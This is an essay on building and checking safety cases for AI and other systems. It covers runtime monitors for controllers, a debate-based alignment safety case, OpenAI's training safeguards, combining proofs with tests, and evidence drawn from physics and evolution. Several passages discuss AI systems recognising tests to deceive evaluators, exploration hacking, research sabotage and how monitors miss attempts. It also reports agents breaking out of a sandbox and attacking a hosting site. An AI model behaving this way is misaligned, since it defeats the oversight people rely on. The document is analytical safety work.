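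The test is even less informative if the system can recognise it. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run their full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the same kind of laboratory test would only have confirmed the good result. An AI system could deceive its testers without anyone programming it to. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that training could in the worst case produce a model that behaves exactly like an aligned one during training and pursues harmful goals once deployed. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports,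 described a similar scenario after leaving the company. Both sources describe a possibility and do not measure how often it happens.

A system's failure rates in testing and in use can differ only as far as test cases can be told from real ones. Suppose the two kinds of case are mixed in equal numbers, and the best possible guesser, seeing exactly what the system sees, can tell which is which with probability (1 + *d*)/2. Then the two failure rates differ by at most *d*. If the guesser is right 51% of the time, *d* is 2%, so a system that never fails in testing could still fail in 2% of real cases. To keep the difference within one in a million, the guesser would have to be right at most 50.00005% of the time. Testers can get close to this by replaying recorded real cases, but this is hardest for the actions that worry them most, because they can't give the system a real opportunity to do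 great harm, and it may recognise a fake one. They also can't be sure of *d*, since the system may be a better guesser than any they have tried.

### Checking assumptions during operation

Engineers can avoid some of these difficulties by checking an assumption each time the proof relies on it. The best-developed methods are for machines that move, and they use differential dynamic logic, a formal language that combines programs with the differential equations of physics. An engineer describes which actions a controller may choose and how the machine then moves, and then proves that the machine stays safe however many times this cycle repeats.

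The proof applies only to the model, so Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer (2014) developed ModelPlex, a method that turns the model into monitors, which are formulas about the machine's state before and after a step. ModelPlex derives each formula together with a proof that the model allows the step whenever the formula is true. The onboard computer only has to insert numbers into the formula and compare them.

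For an invented example, take a car that must stop before a line. A neural network chooses the acceleration every τ = 0.1 seconds. The model assumes that the car accelerates at no more than *A* = 2 m/s² and can always brake at *B* = 5 m/s². The car is travelling at *v* = 10 m/s, and the network proposes full acceleration. In the next tenth of a second the car would cover *vτ* + ½*Aτ*² = 1.01 metres and reach 10.2 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 10.2²/(2*B*), or about 10.40 metres. So the acceleration is safe only if the distance *D* to the line satisfies

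*D* ≥ *vτ* + ½*Aτ*² + (*v* + *Aτ*)²/(2*B*) ≈ 11.41 metres.

The controller monitor checks this condition before the command reaches the engine. If the line is 11 metres away, the condition fails and a simple fallback controller brakes instead. The network can be any size, and engineers can retrain it as often as they like, because the proof depends only on the monitor and the fallback.

The model monitor compares what happened with what the model allows. After a tenth of a second of braking at 5 m/s², the car should be travelling at 9.5 m/s. If the sensors report 9.8 m/s instead, the car is braking at only 2 m/s², perhaps because of ice, and an assumption of the proof is false. The monitor raises an alarm and the fallback brakes as hard as it can, but at 2 m/s² the car needs 24 metres to stop and has only 10. Unlike a controller monitor, which can prevent a bad command, a model monitor can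 detect a false assumption only after the world has departed from the model. ModelPlex can also produce a monitor that checks in advance whether the car would stay safe under any disturbance up to a chosen size. That monitor would have kept the car further from the line if the chosen size had allowed for ice.

VeriPhy, which Brandon Bohrer and colleagues presented in 2018, extends the safety proof from the model to the machine code. It starts from a proved model, adds the monitors and the fallback, replaces real numbers with intervals of machine integers that are certain to contain them, and compiles the result with CakeML, a verified compiler. A proof accompanies each step. Bohrer and colleagues ran the resulting code on an ordinary ground robot. The proof still assumes that the provers and the hardware work correctly and that the physical surroundings match the model. The monitors check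 this last assumption during operation, but only through the sensors, so a speedometer that wrongly reads 9.5 on an icy road would make the check unreliable.

A fallback that often overrules the network makes a machine less useful, so it is better to have a network that never triggers it. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) proved that some networks never do. They use the controller monitor's formula as the specification and prove that the network's output satisfies it in every state of the safe region. This input-output property of the network implies a closed-loop property that holds for unlimited time. The formulas contain products such as *v*², but fast verifiers accept only linear constraints, so their tool splits the problem into linear pieces and reasons exactly only where an approximation would give a false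 counterexample. For networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend to avoid a collision, the tool proved safety in some scenarios and mapped all the unsafe regions in others.

That proof concerns the theoretical network. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (2025), Teuber, Debasmita Lohar and Bernhard Beckert extended the method to finite precision. They treat the problem as a game in which an opponent may disturb the sensor readings, the network's calculation and the resulting action by up to a fixed amount, and they prove that the machine stays safe whatever the opponent does. An automatic tool then chooses number formats whose rounding errors stay within that amount. The proof covers the deployed network, but the model of the car or aircraft still needs a monitor.

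The car's model uses an equation to relate three or four measurable quantities. Nobody can write a comparable monitor for most of what language models do, because no equation describes, for example, how a piece of advice affects the person who reads it. Existing plans for such systems combine theorems about training with experiments on people and models, and present both in a safety case.

### Debate: one theorem and many experiments

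*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases became common in dangerous industries long before AI. Britain, for instance, began to require them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988 killed 167 people. A safety case usually divides one main claim into smaller ones until each has evidence to support it.

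UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed example for a future AI system, a somewhat superhuman agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, such as by reporting false results. People can't check all its work, so the company trains it through debate. One copy of the model, the prover, supports an answer by breaking it into smaller claims. Another copy, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The debate then continues on one of the claims. This repeats until the debate reaches a question simple enough for a person, or a model imitating a person, to judge. The judgement determines which copy gets the reward.

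The theorem compares this short debate with a calculation in which every possible argument and counterargument is expanded and judged. Nobody could run that calculation, but Buhl and colleagues hypothesise that its answers would be right. The proof has to show that two debaters playing as well as they can will reach nearly the same answers by following a single line of argument.

Four claims make up the safety case, each with a different kind of support.

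| Claim | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has found approximately the best play for both sides | A proof that such play is feasible; rewards that have stopped rising; evidence that the model is not avoiding good strategies | Nobody knows how to obtain that last piece of evidence reliably |
| With such play, at most a fraction *ε*′ of answers are wrong | A proof about the debate; trial debates with human judges | Judges' systematic errors; stability |
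| In use, the fraction stays below a slightly larger *ε* | Continued training on the agent's actual work | Works only if single errors do little harm |
| Errors at rate *ε* cannot cause a disaster | An isolated data centre that the company regularly resets | The isolation has to hold |

Supporting the first claim requires ruling out exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them. One proposed experiment freezes the prover and trains the estimator further to beat it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, the prover was probably not benefiting from an estimator that held back. Buhl and colleagues call robust guarantees against exploration hacking a major gap. They admit that their reason for treating it as the main danger is mostly a hunch, and they leave the space for evidence blank.

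The second claim fails if a debater can win with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side has the computing power to find. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras supplied the missing theorem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, published shortly after the sketch. They proved that an honest player in this form of debate can win with about as much computation as its opponent. The theorem assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not change the final answer. When a question isn't stable, the protocol gives no answer, so a failure of this assumption makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. Buhl and colleagues had no evidence about how many real research questions are stable.

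The proof also assumes that the human judges are reliable. Their random mistakes average out in training, but the model learns to exploit systematic ones. The proposed test is to hold debates about mathematics, where the right answer is known. The quantity to measure is the judges' rate of systematic error, and the population is the set of final questions that debates reach. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what error rate would be low enough, and that results from mathematics may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check. The debaters also choose which questions reach the judge, so a weakness that shows up once in 10,000 randomly chosen questions could decide most debates between strong debaters. In earlier experiments, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but this benefit has not extended to cases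 where the difference in information is small or absent.

The third claim relies on online training, which means retraining the agent on its real work at short intervals. If a single decision can lose at most *ρ*, and the company retrains after every *k* decisions, the total loss over *T* decisions is of the order of *ρk*√*T*. If the unknown constant is 1, *k* is 100 and *T* is a million, the total is 100,000*ρ*, which averages a tenth of the worst possible loss per decision. The bound is useful only if *ρ* is small. A separate set of debates checks the agent's final research paper *n* times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. If each check missed an error one time in ten and the checks were independent, all five of five checks would miss it once in 100,000 times, but judges who shared a blind spot would all miss any error that fell within it.

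For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error does as much damage as possible, as if a hostile agent had planned them together. The data centre has no outside connection, and the company resets it after each session. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in a twelve-hour session and *ε* is 0.1%, it may take ten bad actions, so the company has to show that ten coordinated bad actions inside the data centre cannot cause a disaster.

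In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that sandboxing alone should not be relied on to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now considers training frontier models responsible only if they have no live internet access, and it has its strongest models try to escape. These changes bring its training closer to the conditions the sketch requires, but the breakout shows that a company can believe it has met such conditions when it has not.

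The sketch's designers did not think anyone could make a strong argument from it with existing techniques. The 2025 theorem fills one gap, but the experiments are less advanced than the proofs. *Learning Theory* also leaves open how to detect that training has converged, how to hold the error rate at *ε* during use, and how to handle settings where a single error could cause great harm.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

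OpenAI has instead started with safeguards for the models it is training now. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

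The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's guidelines on alignment, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block a run. Automated graders should not see the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so that training does not teach the model to hide that reasoning from monitors. Developers should store agent records where nobody can alter them. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to how the company or its customers use the finished model.

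Much of the rest of OpenAI's list concerns who makes decisions. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, explains that several senior managers should review each safety case and that any of them should be able to veto the training run. The run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The debate sketch does not cover these matters, but it states a bound and shows which claims the bound depends on, so a critic can identify what is missing. OpenAI's list does not combine its safeguards into a bound on the probability of harm, so a reader cannot calculate how much more likely harm would be if one of them failed.

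The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that the list would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried it out, but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is that it works by enumerating risks. He also wanted an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This makes statistical sense because attempts are more frequent than successes, so experimenters can measure their rate with far fewer trials.

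By November 2026, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It also signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

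The strength of the evidence from internal use depends on the claim about detection. If monitors catch a fraction *c* of all attempts, then *n* tasks without a detected attempt bound the true rate by 3/(*cn*), not 3/*n*. Three million such tasks give a bound of one in a million if the monitors catch every attempt, but only one in 100,000 if they catch a tenth. Testers have to measure *c* by planting attempts and counting how many the monitors catch, but real attempts by a capable model may be harder to catch than planted ones.

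### How doubts about the argument add up

Any of these arguments may contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to include that possibility, with claims about the safety of particle colliders as their main case. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) · P(sound) + P(harm | argument unsound) · P(unsound).

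Suppose a proof gives a risk of 10⁻⁹, but the argument has a 10⁻³ probability of being unsound, in which case the risk is 10⁻². The case where the argument is sound contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the case where it is unsound contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵. The total is therefore about 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times the proved figure. The next table shows how the total changes when each number improves.

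| Change | Risk if sound | Chance of being unsound | Risk if unsound | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A stronger theorem | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A better-checked argument | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A safer system even if the argument fails | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

Improving the theorem a thousandfold barely changes the total. Effort is better spent on checking the specification and assumptions, or on safeguards that work even if the proof is wrong. Ordinary tests also help. They could never show a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹, but 30,000 independent trials with no failures would bound the rate at about 10⁻⁴ without relying on the proof.

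The chance of being unsound is a matter of judgement, and 10⁻³ may be too low. About a quarter of the AI-written proofs that Bursuc and colleagues inspected were of the wrong statement. Experts with much at stake also make such errors. Ord and colleagues give the example of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. The bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted because they had assumed that one form of lithium would not react. Safety cases have also failed. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review found that its safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

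The conclusion of an unsound argument may still be true, so harm isn't certain. People are left with the risk they would have estimated without the argument. That estimate may be low for a turn adviser that has flown for years, but for a new kind of AI system that nobody has operated, there may be little reason to put it at 10⁻² rather than 10⁻¹.

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby (2012) found a way to combine a proof with test results, in a paper on systems that have two channels. One channel is complicated and certain to have faults, such as a neural network that drives a car. The other is simple enough that it may be perfect, such as a monitor with a fallback that brakes. An accident requires both to fail. Engineers cannot simply multiply two failure rates, because a situation that is hard for one program is often hard for the other, as Knight and Leveson had found. Littlewood and Rushby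 instead multiply the network's failure rate by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. Whether the monitor contains a fault was settled when engineers built it, and does not depend on the situation the car is in. Even if an imperfect monitor failed every time the network did, the probability of an accident in a given situation would be at most

P(network fails) × P(monitor is imperfect).

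If tests show that the network fails in at most one in 1,000 situations, and the proof and its review justify a probability of 10⁻³ that the monitor has a fault, then the probability that the car fails in a given situation is at most 10⁻⁶. The network tests need 3,000 trials without a failure, whereas showing 10⁻⁶ by testing the whole car would need three million.

The multiplication is valid only if doubts about one channel are independent of doubts about the other. Littlewood and Rushby allow for shared doubts by including a probability *C* that a common mistake ruins both channels, which makes the bound *C* + (1 − *C*) × 10⁻⁶ in this example. An engineer might, for instance, have used the same wrong figure for braking on ice to train the network and write the monitor. If *C* is 10⁻⁵, the bound is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a shared mistake.

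## Evidence from physics, neuroscience and evolution

Some numbers in a safety argument, such as how well a car brakes on ice, come from physics and other sciences outside computing. Trials cannot replace them all, since nobody can run 3,000 trials to find out how often a powerful new agent does irreversible damage. Kosoy's standard for assumptions therefore allows estimates from the sciences, with cautious error margins. Some estimates need far wider margins than others. The error in the speed of light is negligible, but the strength of the evidence that traps are rare can change by a factor of nearly a million, depending on an unsettled question in philosophy.

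### Can a proof describe the physical world?

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification would not give strong guarantees against the main dangers of AI in the near term. He wrote that proofs need complete rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure the world accurately enough to start the calculation. His main example was predicting whether a new virus would harm people. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell of two billion atoms, which was about the limit of what was possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its harm. As for measurement, Google's scientists needed several years and 1.4 petabytes of data to map about a millionth of one human brain.

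Dickson expected proofs to remain useful for software. For instance, engineers verified properties of the program that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. But according to an analysis he cited, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave most of the risk.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who had proposed provably safe infrastructure with the physicist Max Tegmark, answered that people already know the laws governing everyday matter. He relied on the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in ordinary experience. These theories are proven up to energies of about 10¹¹ electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. Engineers use a stack of models, each justified by the one below it, and tables of measured quantities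 such as the viscosity of lubricants, rather than calculating directly from these laws.

Omohundro also pointed out that a proof does not require simulation. For a weight on a spring without friction, the total energy *E* = ½*kx*² + ½*mv*² never changes, so the weight never moves farther than √(2*E*/*k*) from its resting point. To bound the motion, the engineer needs only an upper limit on the starting energy, not the exact starting position and speed.

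A critic in the same discussion doubted that knowing the basic laws helps much. The approximations that connect quantum theory to bridges or semiconductors differ from case to case, and scientists find them partly by measuring the materials and structures themselves. Someone who knew only quantum theory could not work out in practice how water freezes under pressure. Carroll's claim may still be true and would rule out certain surprises, but it does not supply the numbers engineers need.

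The car from the previous section tests both positions. It travels at *v* = 10 m/s and is 11 metres from the line. Friction limits its braking to about *μg*, where *g* is 9.81 m/s² and *μ* is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, so it needs at least *v*²/(2*μg*) to stop. With *μ* = 0.7, a typical value for dry asphalt, that is 7.3 metres. With *μ* = 0.1, a typical value for ice, it is 51 metres. Dickson is right that nobody can derive *μ* from quantum theory or measure every patch of ice in advance, but the proof needs only a lower limit on *μ*. If engineers prove safety for every *μ* of at least 0.1, the car may travel at no more than 4.6 m/s at 11 metres from the line, compared with 12.3 m/s if they could rely on dry asphalt. The car has to drive more slowly because engineers don't know the road surface, but the proof fails only on surfaces more slippery than the limit.

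The method works here because a single measurable number summarises what matters about the road, and more friction always helps. Nobody has found a number like that for the harm a virus can do, so Dickson's objection still holds for his own example. Omohundro wanted DNA synthesisers to make only sequences that a responsible body has approved with a digital signature; he did not propose to prove that a virus is harmless. A proof can cover the signature check, but people would still have to judge the harm.

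The error margins in engineering tables also assume that nobody is working against the design. Omohundro gave the example of Rowhammer, an attack on computer memory. Reading one memory cell leaves the others unchanged in the digital model of a chip, but an attacker who repeatedly reads certain cells in a real chip can flip bits in their neighbours and so steal cryptographic keys. He concluded that formal models must include ways someone could break their assumptions, for instance by tampering with the manufacture of steel beams. A critic went further, arguing that the rules for building bridges produce safe bridges when the designer wants one, but that a designer who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably follow every rule and still succeed. If an AI is searching for such failures, margins measured in ordinary use are too narrow.

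### Limits that hold against any opponent

Some physical laws limit what even a hostile AI can do. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If an inspector sends a chip a random number and receives the correct signed reply within 10 milliseconds, whatever replied is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel both ways. This limit is reliable but loose, since light moves about a third more slowly in optical fibre and network equipment adds delays. For a chip 500 kilometres away, the inspector may only be able to tell that it is within 1,500. The inspector also has to assume that nobody has copied the chip's secret key, and attacks like TEE.fail show that keys can be copied.

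Energy also limits how many possibilities a computer can search. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A machine that tried every possible 256-bit key and erased one bit for each would need at least 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, more than the Sun gives off in 10²² years. For a 128-bit key it would need about 10¹⁸ joules, which the world uses in roughly 14 hours. Landauer's limit therefore rules out this kind of search for a 256-bit key but not for a 128-bit one. It does not rule out a mathematical shortcut, and in principle a computer that never erases anything could avoid the limit.

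The energy limit is too loose to be of much use for AI hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip, announced in 2022, draws up to 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, more than 200 million times the minimum needed to erase one bit. A cap on a data centre's electricity therefore limits its computation tightly only if engineers also make an assumption about its chips' efficiency.

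### How physicists checked that a collider was safe

Before CERN switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, physicists had to support the assumption that its collisions would not destroy the Earth. One fear was that the collisions might create microscopic black holes. Theory predicted that these would evaporate at once. In a safety review for CERN, John Ellis and colleagues (2008) also gave an argument that does not depend on that prediction: cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years.

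Let *E* be the total energy of two protons that collide head-on. A cosmic ray that hits a proton at rest gives an equally violent collision if its energy is *E*²/(2*mc*²), where *mc*² is the proton's rest energy, about 9.4 × 10⁸ electronvolts. The collider reaches an *E* of 1.3 × 10¹³ electronvolts, so a cosmic ray needs about 9 × 10¹⁶ electronvolts to match it. Detectors have recorded one with 3.2 × 10²⁰ electronvolts, as Omohundro mentions. Ellis and colleagues calculated that cosmic rays have already repeated the collider's whole programme on the Earth about 100,000 times.

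However, a black hole made by a cosmic ray would keep most of the ray's speed and might fly straight through the Earth, while one made by a head-on collision could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano (2008) therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast ones too. They calculated that any black hole able to destroy the Earth within the Sun's lifetime would have destroyed such stars long before they reached their observed ages.

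Another weakness is that people could only find the Earth intact, because otherwise nobody would be there to look. The survival of distant stars avoids this problem unless the disaster spreads. For example, a collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy would expand at nearly the speed of light and kill observers before they saw it. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom (2005) used the Earth's age to address this case. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, but the Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that natural disasters of this kind happen at most once in a billion years.

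The collider argument is convincing because nearly the same collisions had happened many times in nature, where people could observe the results, and because physicists examined each difference between the natural and artificial collisions. The argument could still contain a mistake, and that possibility probably accounts for most of the remaining risk. Powerful AI agents have not had 100,000 natural trials, so the corresponding assumptions about AI need other evidence.

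### What brains can show

People are the only known example of general intelligence, and they learn from little data. Alex Warstadt and colleagues (2023) estimated that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or 150,000 times as many. The comparison supports the assumption that a general learner can learn from far less data than current models use.

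It does not show how much data a particular algorithm would need, because a child also sees, touches and acts, and starts with what evolution has built in. The human genome limits the inherited part to about 750 megabytes (three billion base pairs at two bits each). Most of the genome has little to do with thinking, so the real figure could be many times smaller. A number this uncertain cannot supply the prior that Bengio and colleagues' guardrail needs.

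In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed seven ways brain research might make AI safer. These include simulating the senses, training AI on brain recordings and working out which quantities the brain reduces as it learns. They note that people perform well in unfamiliar conditions and explore the world safely, but also wage war, are biased and are easy to manipulate. They therefore suggest copying only selected properties of the brain. Many of the proposals were at a very early stage.

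Models of brains and behaviour have improved since then. Eric Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching videos, and it also predicted the neurons' responses to new kinds of images. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of Llama on more than ten million choices that 60,000 people made in 160 psychological experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, usually predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological theories. A model like this could stand in for a person in simulations. However, its accuracy on common laboratory choices is no evidence about the rare, disastrous mistakes that matter for quantilizers and delegating agents.

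Some safety arguments also assume that an AI can find out what people value. Behaviour alone is not enough to determine this, since someone who loses a chess game may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) proved that even a preference for simple explanations does not rule out wrong interpretations of behaviour. Knowledge of the brain could help if it showed which processes evaluate outcomes and which make plans. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that certain dopamine neurons fire when a reward is better than expected, a response much like the error signal in reinforcement learning. But Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson (1998) found that rats with almost no dopamine still showed signs of enjoying sugar, although they no longer sought food. Wanting something and liking it are therefore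 partly separate in the brain, and neither is the same as valuing it after reflection.

Research on human error does not support the delegating agent's assumption that its advisor never makes a fatal mistake. HEART, a 1986 method for estimating human error in industries such as nuclear power, assigns an error probability of about 0.0004 to a completely familiar, well-practised task and 0.55 to an unfamiliar one done in a hurry. Most of these errors are not fatal, but an advisor who takes over halfway through an AI's plan is closer to the unfamiliar case, where the error rate is more than 1,000 times as high.

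One variant of delegative reinforcement learning requires even more of the advisor. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* notes that it relies on the human as an oracle for expected utility, so the human must judge how good a situation's outcome would be on average. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) showed that such judgements can change with the wording of the options. They described a disease that threatened 600 people and offered a choice between a certain result and a gamble. 72% chose the certain result when it was worded as "200 people will be saved", but only 22% did when it was worded as "400 people will die".

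Similarity between a brain and a network is weak evidence for a theorem's premise. Mineault and colleagues use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the task a brain solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. Two systems can solve the same task with different algorithms, and a theorem about learning usually concerns the algorithm. Comparisons between brains and networks also average over ordinary inputs, while a proof has to cover the worst input. Daniel Yamins and colleagues (2014) found that networks trained to recognise objects also predicted the responses of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex, but networks of this type give wrong answers when an image is changed in ways people can't see.

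### Does intelligence have a simple core?

Regret bounds are theorems about agents with short mathematical definitions, so they would be of little use if a strong AI could only be a vast collection of tricks. Kosoy argued in 2018 that evolution is some evidence against this. Natural selection shaped the brain for prehistoric problems, yet people used it to land on the Moon. If intelligence were a set of unrelated methods, each for one kind of problem, selection on prehistoric problems would almost never have produced a brain that could also design rockets. But if there is a simple algorithm that solves very many kinds of problem, trial and error has a reasonable chance of finding it, because simple things are easier to find.

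A critic suggested a third possibility, that intelligence consists of many innovations, each of which helps a little with a broad range of tasks. He compared it to the human body, which he said has no simple core but many features useful for handling all sorts of objects. Kosoy replied that the body does have a simple core, consisting of a spine, jointed limbs and hands with fingers. She thought that everything else makes the body more efficient, and that a theory that ignores small differences in efficiency would probably need only a few innovations.

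A calculation with invented numbers shows how far her argument goes. Suppose someone considers a simple core, many broad innovations and many narrow tricks equally likely. The chance of getting a brain that can reach the Moon is one half with either a simple core or broad innovations, and one in 1,000 with narrow tricks. After the Moon landing, narrow tricks have a probability of about 0.1%, and the other two have almost exactly 50% each. The argument is strong against narrow tricks but gives no reason to prefer a simple core to broad innovations. The landing also depended on knowledge that people had accumulated over centuries, so it is not evidence about a single brain.

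A simple core may still learn something complicated. A few lines of mathematics describe how engineers train neural networks, but the trained weights contain the structureless errors that made Gross and colleagues' proofs so loose. A simple core would therefore help more with proving a regret bound than with proving a property of the weights.

### Are traps rare?

An agent can't learn by trial and error alone in a world with traps, so it would help to know that traps are rare. Kosoy pointed out that evolution is a kind of trial and error. In billions of years, no random change to a gene has destroyed all life, so destruction on that scale must be hard to cause. She also thought it would be hard for a single person or a small group to lead all of humanity into a trap.

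Her critic replied that most species have died out. A disaster that killed 99% of people would not end life on Earth, but no one should accept it in a safety argument. Some organisms have also done great damage to others. About 2.4 billion years ago, bacteria began to fill the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to many other organisms and may have helped to freeze much of the planet.

The critic also argued that people have avoided some traps by thinking. Nobody started a nuclear war to see what would happen, and governments banned CFCs, the ozone-destroying gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, because chemists understood the danger. Kosoy answered that governments acted on CFCs only once some damage was apparent. The history supports both. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole, but the worldwide treaty came two years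 after that report.

This matters for agents that act on a hypothesis picked at random. The critic noted that if such an agent assigned 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war is beneficial, it would start a war with 5% probability in each learning period. Kosoy expected the right kind of agent to discard the hypothesis before acting on it, but she had no proof.

She then proposed a more careful version of the assumption. Evolution, humanity, individual people and perhaps AI form a series of learners, each more powerful than the one before and able to use what the earlier ones learned. The assumption is that each learner rarely falls into traps once it has this knowledge. This may describe the past well, but it still has to be established in a safety argument for AI. Kosoy suggested that the world may be forgiving only towards agents that do not optimise too hard, and she remarked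 that her explanation of humanity's survival was not encouraging about AI.

### Only survivors can look back

The survival of life on Earth is also weaker evidence than it seems, for the same reason as in the collider argument. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, studied this effect when asking whether human intelligence was easy to evolve. Even if such intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, every civilisation would find that it had evolved on its own planet. Philosophers disagree about how much people can learn from their own existence.

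According to the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers who exist. Under the self-indication assumption, they should also favour theories on which more observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a coin toss. Heads creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10, and tails creates 1,000 people in rooms 1 to 1,000. Someone wakes up in one of the first ten rooms. Under self-sampling alone, this was certain after heads but had only a 1% chance after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Adding self-indication multiplies the odds of tails by 100, because tails creates 100 times as many people. This cancels the difference, so the probability of heads is one half.

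The same reasoning applies to traps. Suppose 90% of planets with life escape every trap on one theory, and one in a million does on another. Under self-sampling, the Earth's survival favours neither theory, because all observers live on planets that escaped. Under self-indication, it favours the safer theory by a factor of 900,000. An engineer who wants a cautious error margin has to use the self-sampling result and give survival no weight.

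Self-indication also gives some cause for concern. We have seen no sign of life from other planets, so something must stop most planets from producing civilisations that spread through space. Shulman and Bostrom point out that self-indication at first favours explanations in which the obstacle comes after intelligence evolves, because more observers like us would then exist. One such explanation is that civilisations almost always destroy themselves. Someone who uses self-indication to argue that past traps were rare therefore has a reason to expect traps ahead, though the possibility that observers live in computer simulations complicates this conclusion.

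Better evidence comes from events that did not have to happen for people to exist. Octopuses developed memory and tool use separately from humans. Their last common ancestor with humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm with a very primitive nervous system. Crows and elephants also became intelligent independently. This suggests that flexible learning is not extremely hard for evolution to find, which gives some support to Kosoy's simple core. But nervous systems evolved only once, and Shulman notes in a set of slides that luck may have given the common ancestor a brain unusually easy to extend. The step from a crow's intelligence to a human's may also be very hard. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution moderately or not at all, depending on how the philosophical dispute is settled.

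The equivalent for traps would be a record of disasters that did not threaten the people who now study them. The Moon's craters are such a record for asteroids, because impacts there harm nobody on Earth. No similar record exists for disasters that intelligent species bring on themselves.

The table lists the parameters that these sciences can help to estimate.

| Parameter | Source | Best evidence | Main doubt |
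|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest distance of a chip that replies in a given time | Physics | The speed of light | Someone may have copied the chip's key |
| Number of keys an attacker can try | Physics | Landauer's limit | Mathematical shortcuts; computers that erase nothing |
| Lowest friction between tyre and road | Physics and measurement | Braking tests | Surfaces that nobody tested; tampering |
| Risk from collisions at a new energy | Physics and astronomy | Cosmic rays and the ages of dense stars | A mistake in the argument |
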